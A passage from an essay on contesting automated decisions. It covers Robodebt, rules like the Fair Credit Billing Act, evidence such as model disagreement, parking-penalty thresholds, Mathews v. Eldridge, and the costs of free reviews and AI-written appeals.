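The argument that settlement saves resources is stronger when one system makes every decision. Some economists believe that courts need to decide only a few representative cases, and one binding ruling on averaging could have settled the central question for all 433,000 people. But this works only if the operator applies the ruling to everyone. Robodebt's operator had already lost hundreds of cases, so a few hundred more private cases might not have ended the scheme any sooner.

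Fiss's objection is strongest when the rule itself is at fault, as with averaging or the unlawful procedure behind England's void rail convictions, and much weaker for an isolated mistake, such as a misread number plate. Settling an isolated case quickly does not harm other people, provided the operator records the reason and checks whether the mistake recurs.

Fiss also doubted that anyone could tell in advance which cases are suitable for settlement and which need a judgment. That remains difficult, but an automated system makes it easier to correct mistakes afterwards. Once one person wins a challenge, the operator can search its records for everyone affected by the same rule and reopen their cases, as Michigan's unemployment agency eventually did with its fraud findings.

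## Which guarantees keep the right to contest usable

An operator can reopen every affected case only after someone contests one. Lawyers and computer scientists have proposed many rules to make people more likely to contest decisions, and some of these rules have worked for decades in older systems such as credit card billing.

### Rights with and without details

Kaminski and Urban sort rights to contest into four types, based on how much of the procedure the law fixes in advance and whether it gives people grounds on which to win as well as a process. According to *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), a "contestation rule" in their scheme sets out details such as the notice and the deadlines for complaining and replying. A "contestation standard" gives people a right to contest but leaves the details to whoever applies it later.

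GDPR Article 22 sets little more than a general standard. It gives no deadline for contesting a decision and doesn't define what counts as a good reason to reverse one.

The American Fair Credit Billing Act, another law that Kaminski and Urban studied, is much more specific. Cardholders have 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Cardholders can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The act also lists what counts as a billing error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived.

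People without lawyers benefit most when the law fixes details such as deadlines. They can check whether a company missed a 30-day deadline, but they are unlikely to go to court over whether its delay was reasonable. Legislators can't foresee every kind of error, however, so a law could fix the deadlines and prices while leaving the grounds for contesting a decision open.

### Recommendations for government systems

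In January 2024, officials, technology companies, academics and advocates met to discuss how people could challenge government decisions made with AI. The organisers then made 17 recommendations in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024). They wanted binding federal standards that built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

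They recommended that an agency tell the public before it adopts a system, so that people can challenge the system before it harms anyone. The agency should also tell each person that automation played a part in their case, how the agency reached the decision, and what they would need to show to overturn it.

Other recommendations would make it possible to check a decision later. Agencies should record each version of the software and its data so they can reproduce the original result. Contractors should not be able to block a challenge by claiming trade secrecy. Agencies should also test the appeal process on real cases before launch, without leaving anyone in the test worse off than under the old system.

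Landau and colleagues also insist that software must not replace legal criteria. If the law grants care that is medically necessary, a patient should be able to present any evidence of medical need, including a complication that the software has no field for.

Finally, they want agencies to plan for abandoning a system if people prove unable to contest its decisions. They suggest monitoring the number of challenges, because a high number may reveal a flaw, though Robodebt showed that a low number doesn't rule one out.

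### Evidence as well as explanations

An explanation may tell people why a decision went against them without helping them overturn it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, by Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König, gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances. This seems backwards and suggests that the model misjudges some applicants like her, but it doesn't show that the model misjudged her.

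The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. The simplest is evidence of a data error that changed the result, such as another person's court judgment on the applicant's file. Another is relevant evidence that the software did not take into account. For example, if software flags a student for cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

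The third kind is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose a bank could have chosen any of 100 models with the same accuracy, and 70 of them would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. If the applicant's data justify approval, 70 models are wrong. If they justify refusal, 30 are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of getting this case wrong. In general, the minimum is the smaller of the two shares:

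min(a, 1 − a)

Here a is the share of models that would approve. The figure measures how unreliable the bank's method is for this applicant. It doesn't mean this refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the bank may have picked one of the models that got it right. It is still a good reason for a person to look at the file. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* proposes a similarly low threshold for review, arguing that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough.

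*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes letting people gather evidence by testing the software themselves. They would have 30 days to ask for access and could run up to 50 variations through the version of the software that rejected them, without seeing its code. In an invented example, an employer's software rejects Maria, who is 58, with a score of 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

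Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among those that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. In four of the failed cases, the organisation had given a detailed explanation. Stewart accepts that these figures almost certainly reflect which cases people pursue, since lawyers tend to turn down cases they cannot prove. A single researcher also classified all the cases. The figures therefore don't show how many more people would win if they could test the software.

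Companies might cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did with emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators. Stewart would also let only licensed representatives test fraud-detection software, because fraudsters could use the tests to learn what the software looks for.

### A guarantee for each pressure

The table matches the main obstacles to contesting with a guarantee against each, and gives examples of where it already exists.

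| Obstacle | Guarantee | How far it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Price gap | Free review, with the discount frozen or the price gap capped | Free parking appeals in England; some councils renew the discount |
| Default | No serious penalty for silence alone | New York courts refuse most default judgments if their notice comes back undelivered |
| Effort | Contesting is as easy as accepting | In the GDPR for withdrawing consent; proposed for reviews in Colorado |
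| Missing information | Reasons and evidence come with the notice | Long established in American disability benefits; testing the software is only a proposal |
| Early waiver | No waiver before the person knows the decision | EU consumer rules on out-of-court processes |
| Deferential reviewer | Enough time, the full file and power to change the outcome | Independent parking adjudicators; proposed in Colorado for reviews by companies |
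| One fault, many victims | Group challenges | Class actions in the United States and Australia |
| Hidden errors | Random audits and published contest and overturn rates | Parking tribunals publish rates; regular audits of uncontested decisions are mostly a proposal |

Most of these guarantees exist somewhere, but usually without the others. A free appeal does little for someone who never received notice of the decision, and even a clear notice is of little use if contesting the decision means losing a discount.

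### The £100 penalty again

In the earlier example, a £100 penalty has a 50% discount for prompt payment and takes £20 worth of time to contest, so the contest threshold is 70%. A council can lower this threshold by reducing what people pay if they lose, the time they spend, or both.

| Change | Cost of losing | Cost of contesting | Contest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £20 | 70% |
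| Simpler process | £100 | £5 | 55% |
| Price gap capped at £10 | £60 | £20 | 50% |
| Discount frozen | £50 | £20 | 40% |
| Discount frozen and simpler process | £50 | £5 | 10% |

Simplifying the process alone cannot bring the threshold below 50%, because a person who contests and loses still pays twice as much as one who accepts. Freezing the discount removes that limit, and each pound's worth of time saved then lowers the threshold by two percentage points.

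English councils differ on whether motorists can still get the discount after a failed challenge. Lewisham Council's *Appeal against parking penalties* warns that anyone whose challenge fails will owe the full amount, while other councils offer the discount again. Central Bedfordshire Council's *Parking fines* says that motorists don't have to produce evidence at the tribunal, which makes contesting a fine less work.

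The Windsor and Maidenhead pilot gave drivers a 25% discount if they lost at the last stage of appeal, which limited the extra cost of contesting. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Parking Offences* (2014) that motorists previously got no discount at that stage. TransportXtra's *Windsor & Maidenhead offers 25% discount to drivers who lose PCN appeals* reports that the roads minister wanted to see the pilot's effect before considering the discount for the whole country.

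Deadlines can also apply to the institution. If an English council doesn't answer a formal objection to a parking penalty within 56 days, the law treats the council as having accepted it.

### Sorting cases by what is at stake

Some decisions need fewer guarantees than others. American courts use a test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the government owes someone. They consider what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to cause a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

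George Eldridge received disability benefits until a state agency concluded, from medical reports and a questionnaire, that he had recovered. He argued that the government should have held a hearing before stopping the payments. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had required such hearings for people on welfare, who might have nothing else to live on.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that eligibility for disability benefits doesn't depend on poverty, that doctors can usually explain a medical condition well in writing, and that hearings for everyone would be expensive. The agency had already told him its reasons, offered him access to the evidence and invited a response before its final decision. He could also have a hearing later and recover the lost benefits if he won.

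In Mathews v. Eldridge (text published by the Social Security Administration), the Supreme Court acknowledged that review after benefits stopped took more than a year. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and furniture after the payments ended. Back pay does not reverse such losses, so a right to review after a decision takes effect needs either a short deadline or a pause in the penalty.

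The Court also considered two overturn rates. Reviewers had reversed 58.6% of the decisions appealed at one stage, but only 3.3% of all decisions. The Court gave neither figure much weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal.

A rough calculation shows how the test can sort automated decisions. Suppose a five-minute human check costs £3 and reduces wrongful decisions from 5% to 3%. For a £70 parking penalty, the check prevents an average loss of £1.40, so it costs more than it saves. For a benefit of £100 a week that would stop for 20 weeks, it prevents an average loss of £40. The Court used no such formula. £100 also means much more to someone who needs it for rent, which strengthens the case for checking benefit decisions.

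On this reasoning, it is reasonable for software to issue a parking penalty and for someone who ignores it to owe a fixed sum, as long as a free review is available. But before an institution stops someone's income or gives them a criminal record, it should confirm that the notice arrived, and a person should examine the evidence even if nobody replies.

Limited legal help can go to the cases where the claimant could lose the most and a mistake is most likely. *Gideon Meets Goldberg* (2009) proposed using these criteria to choose the welfare hearings in which claimants would have a right to a lawyer.

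In 1976 the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the *Mathews* test for concentrating on accuracy and cost and neglecting people's interest in dignity and equal treatment. This criticism matters more for accusations than for parking fines. If a benefits agency wrongly accuses someone of fraud, that person loses more than money, and a test that ignores the other losses will undervalue the chance to respond.

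### Human treatment for people who can afford it

If a human decision costs extra, wealthier people will find it easier to buy. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* defines its title as the "unearned ability to bypass AI" and receive personal treatment from people instead. For example, software that assesses the risk of child mistreatment can examine the records of families who use public insurance for mental health care, but families who pay for private therapists leave no such records.

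Lévesque also describes how social media companies moderate most posts with crude automated tools but give prominent users extra human review. Meta has extended extra review to all users, but its Oversight Board, which examines the company's moderation decisions, noted that prominent users still got priority.

Where software is more accurate, someone who pays for a human may be getting a decision that is more likely to be wrong. The advantage is having the choice, since a wealthy applicant with an unusual case can pay for a person to consider it, while a poorer applicant with the same case has to accept the software's decision.

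Lévesque considers offering human treatment to everyone the most direct remedy. Organisations should also report how many people they exempt from automation and who those people are. Forcing software on the wealthy would equalise treatment too, but Lévesque warns that it could simply spread the harm.

A free review after the decision would reduce this advantage at much lower cost than having a person make the first decision for everyone. Some advantage would remain, because a wealthier customer could still pay for a person to decide first. Insurers and lenders could offer that as an extra service, but a public agency would find it hard to justify selling a better chance of a correct benefit decision.

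### Challenging the whole system

An individual appeal may correct one decision without changing the rule behind it. According to Verfassungsblog, court remedies generally concern how decisions affect specific people rather than groups. Group challenges partly address this limitation.

Walter Barry and others in Michigan lost public assistance because a database wrongly showed that they had outstanding warrants for serious crimes. Columbia University's *Contestability and Law* describes how they sued together in *Barry v. Lyon* and won in 2016, when a federal appeals court found that the state had denied them due process. Suing alone would have made little financial sense for someone receiving a small payment.

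*Contestable AI by Design* would also let third parties contest decisions on behalf of individuals and groups. A charity that sees the same mistake in 50 cases could challenge the rule behind it without asking each client to appeal separately. The charity would need access to records, and the organisation that made the decisions would need to be obliged to reopen other people's cases if the charity won.

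Publishing appeal results would help people who have no charity to represent them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. Robodebt debtors could have used such a register to find the tribunal's decisions against averaging. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal's *Annual Statistics Report 2017/18* (2020) already gives appeal rates per penalty and separates cases that authorities dropped from those that adjudicators allowed.

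An organisation can hold audits mainly for show. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied more than 500,000 decisions by the American board that hears veterans' appeals. The board randomly selected draft decisions for a team of skilled lawyers to check for legal errors. The selected cases fared no better in the courts than the others. Ames and colleagues concluded that the board used the programme to reassure Congress that its decisions were accurate.

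Random selection revealed this failure because it let the researchers compare cases that lawyers had checked with similar cases that lawyers hadn't. An auditor of automated decisions should therefore work independently of the operator, publish the errors found, and check later whether the error rate has fallen.

### What the guarantees would cost

Organisations will probably pass some of the cost of free reviews on to customers. If a review costs £30 and 3% of customers ask for one, spreading the cost over everyone adds £0.90 to each price, which is a small amount to pay for protection against a wrong decision. If 30% ask, it adds £9, which may be too much for a low-priced service. But a company with that many contested decisions should probably improve how it makes them first.

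Freezing discounts also reduces the income from people who contest and lose. A council could make up the difference by charging everyone slightly more. People who accept their penalties would then help pay for other people's objections, much as taxpayers help pay for courts they may never use.

AI-written appeals could raise the cost much further. Landau and colleagues call for research on "out-of-control" contestability, such as bots flooding agencies with comments on proposed rules. Unlike comments, appeals are limited because each person can only appeal decisions about themselves, but that limit is high. If people took 10% of London's annual traffic penalties to the tribunal, it would receive about 946,000 appeals instead of 48,000.

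Drafting tools that make contesting easier also change the case for freezing discounts. If the discount is frozen and contesting takes almost no effort, the contest threshold falls to nearly zero, so even people with hopeless cases have a reason to object. A small, fixed price gap could discourage them. In the £100 example, if accepting costs £50 and losing costs £55, the threshold is about 9% when contesting takes no time. This is a fairer filter than a long form, which mainly deters people who struggle with forms. People on low incomes should still be exempt from the gap, since even £5 could stop someone with no money to spare.

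Organisations can also group appeals that raise the same point, decide one carefully and apply the answer to all of them. They shouldn't reject an appeal because software wrote it. Fluent software-written letters make it harder to judge how strongly people feel, but evidence such as a photograph of the wrong road sign is just as strong whoever drafted the letter.

More appeals can also mean longer delays, including for people with urgent cases. Reviewers can take the urgent ones first, and a deadline like the 56-day rule gives the institution a reason to employ enough staff. However, automatically granting every appeal that gets a late reply would be dangerous where it could harm other people, for example by restoring a banned driver's licence. In such cases the institution should lose money for the delay instead.

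Customers should keep the right to a human review even when they choose a cheap machine decision, because they can't know beforehand whether they will need it, and on the figures above keeping it costs them £0.90. The remaining objection is that people should be free to give up the right. Easterbrook's defence of plea bargaining supports this objection, since a customer who is happy with the software gains nothing from a review they won't use. But nobody has to use the review, and the company can still let software decide first and share most of the savings.

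Waivers make more sense once a person knows the decision and what they would give up. A tenant who ticks a box while applying for a flat doesn't yet know the decision, so they should still be able to contest a refusal.
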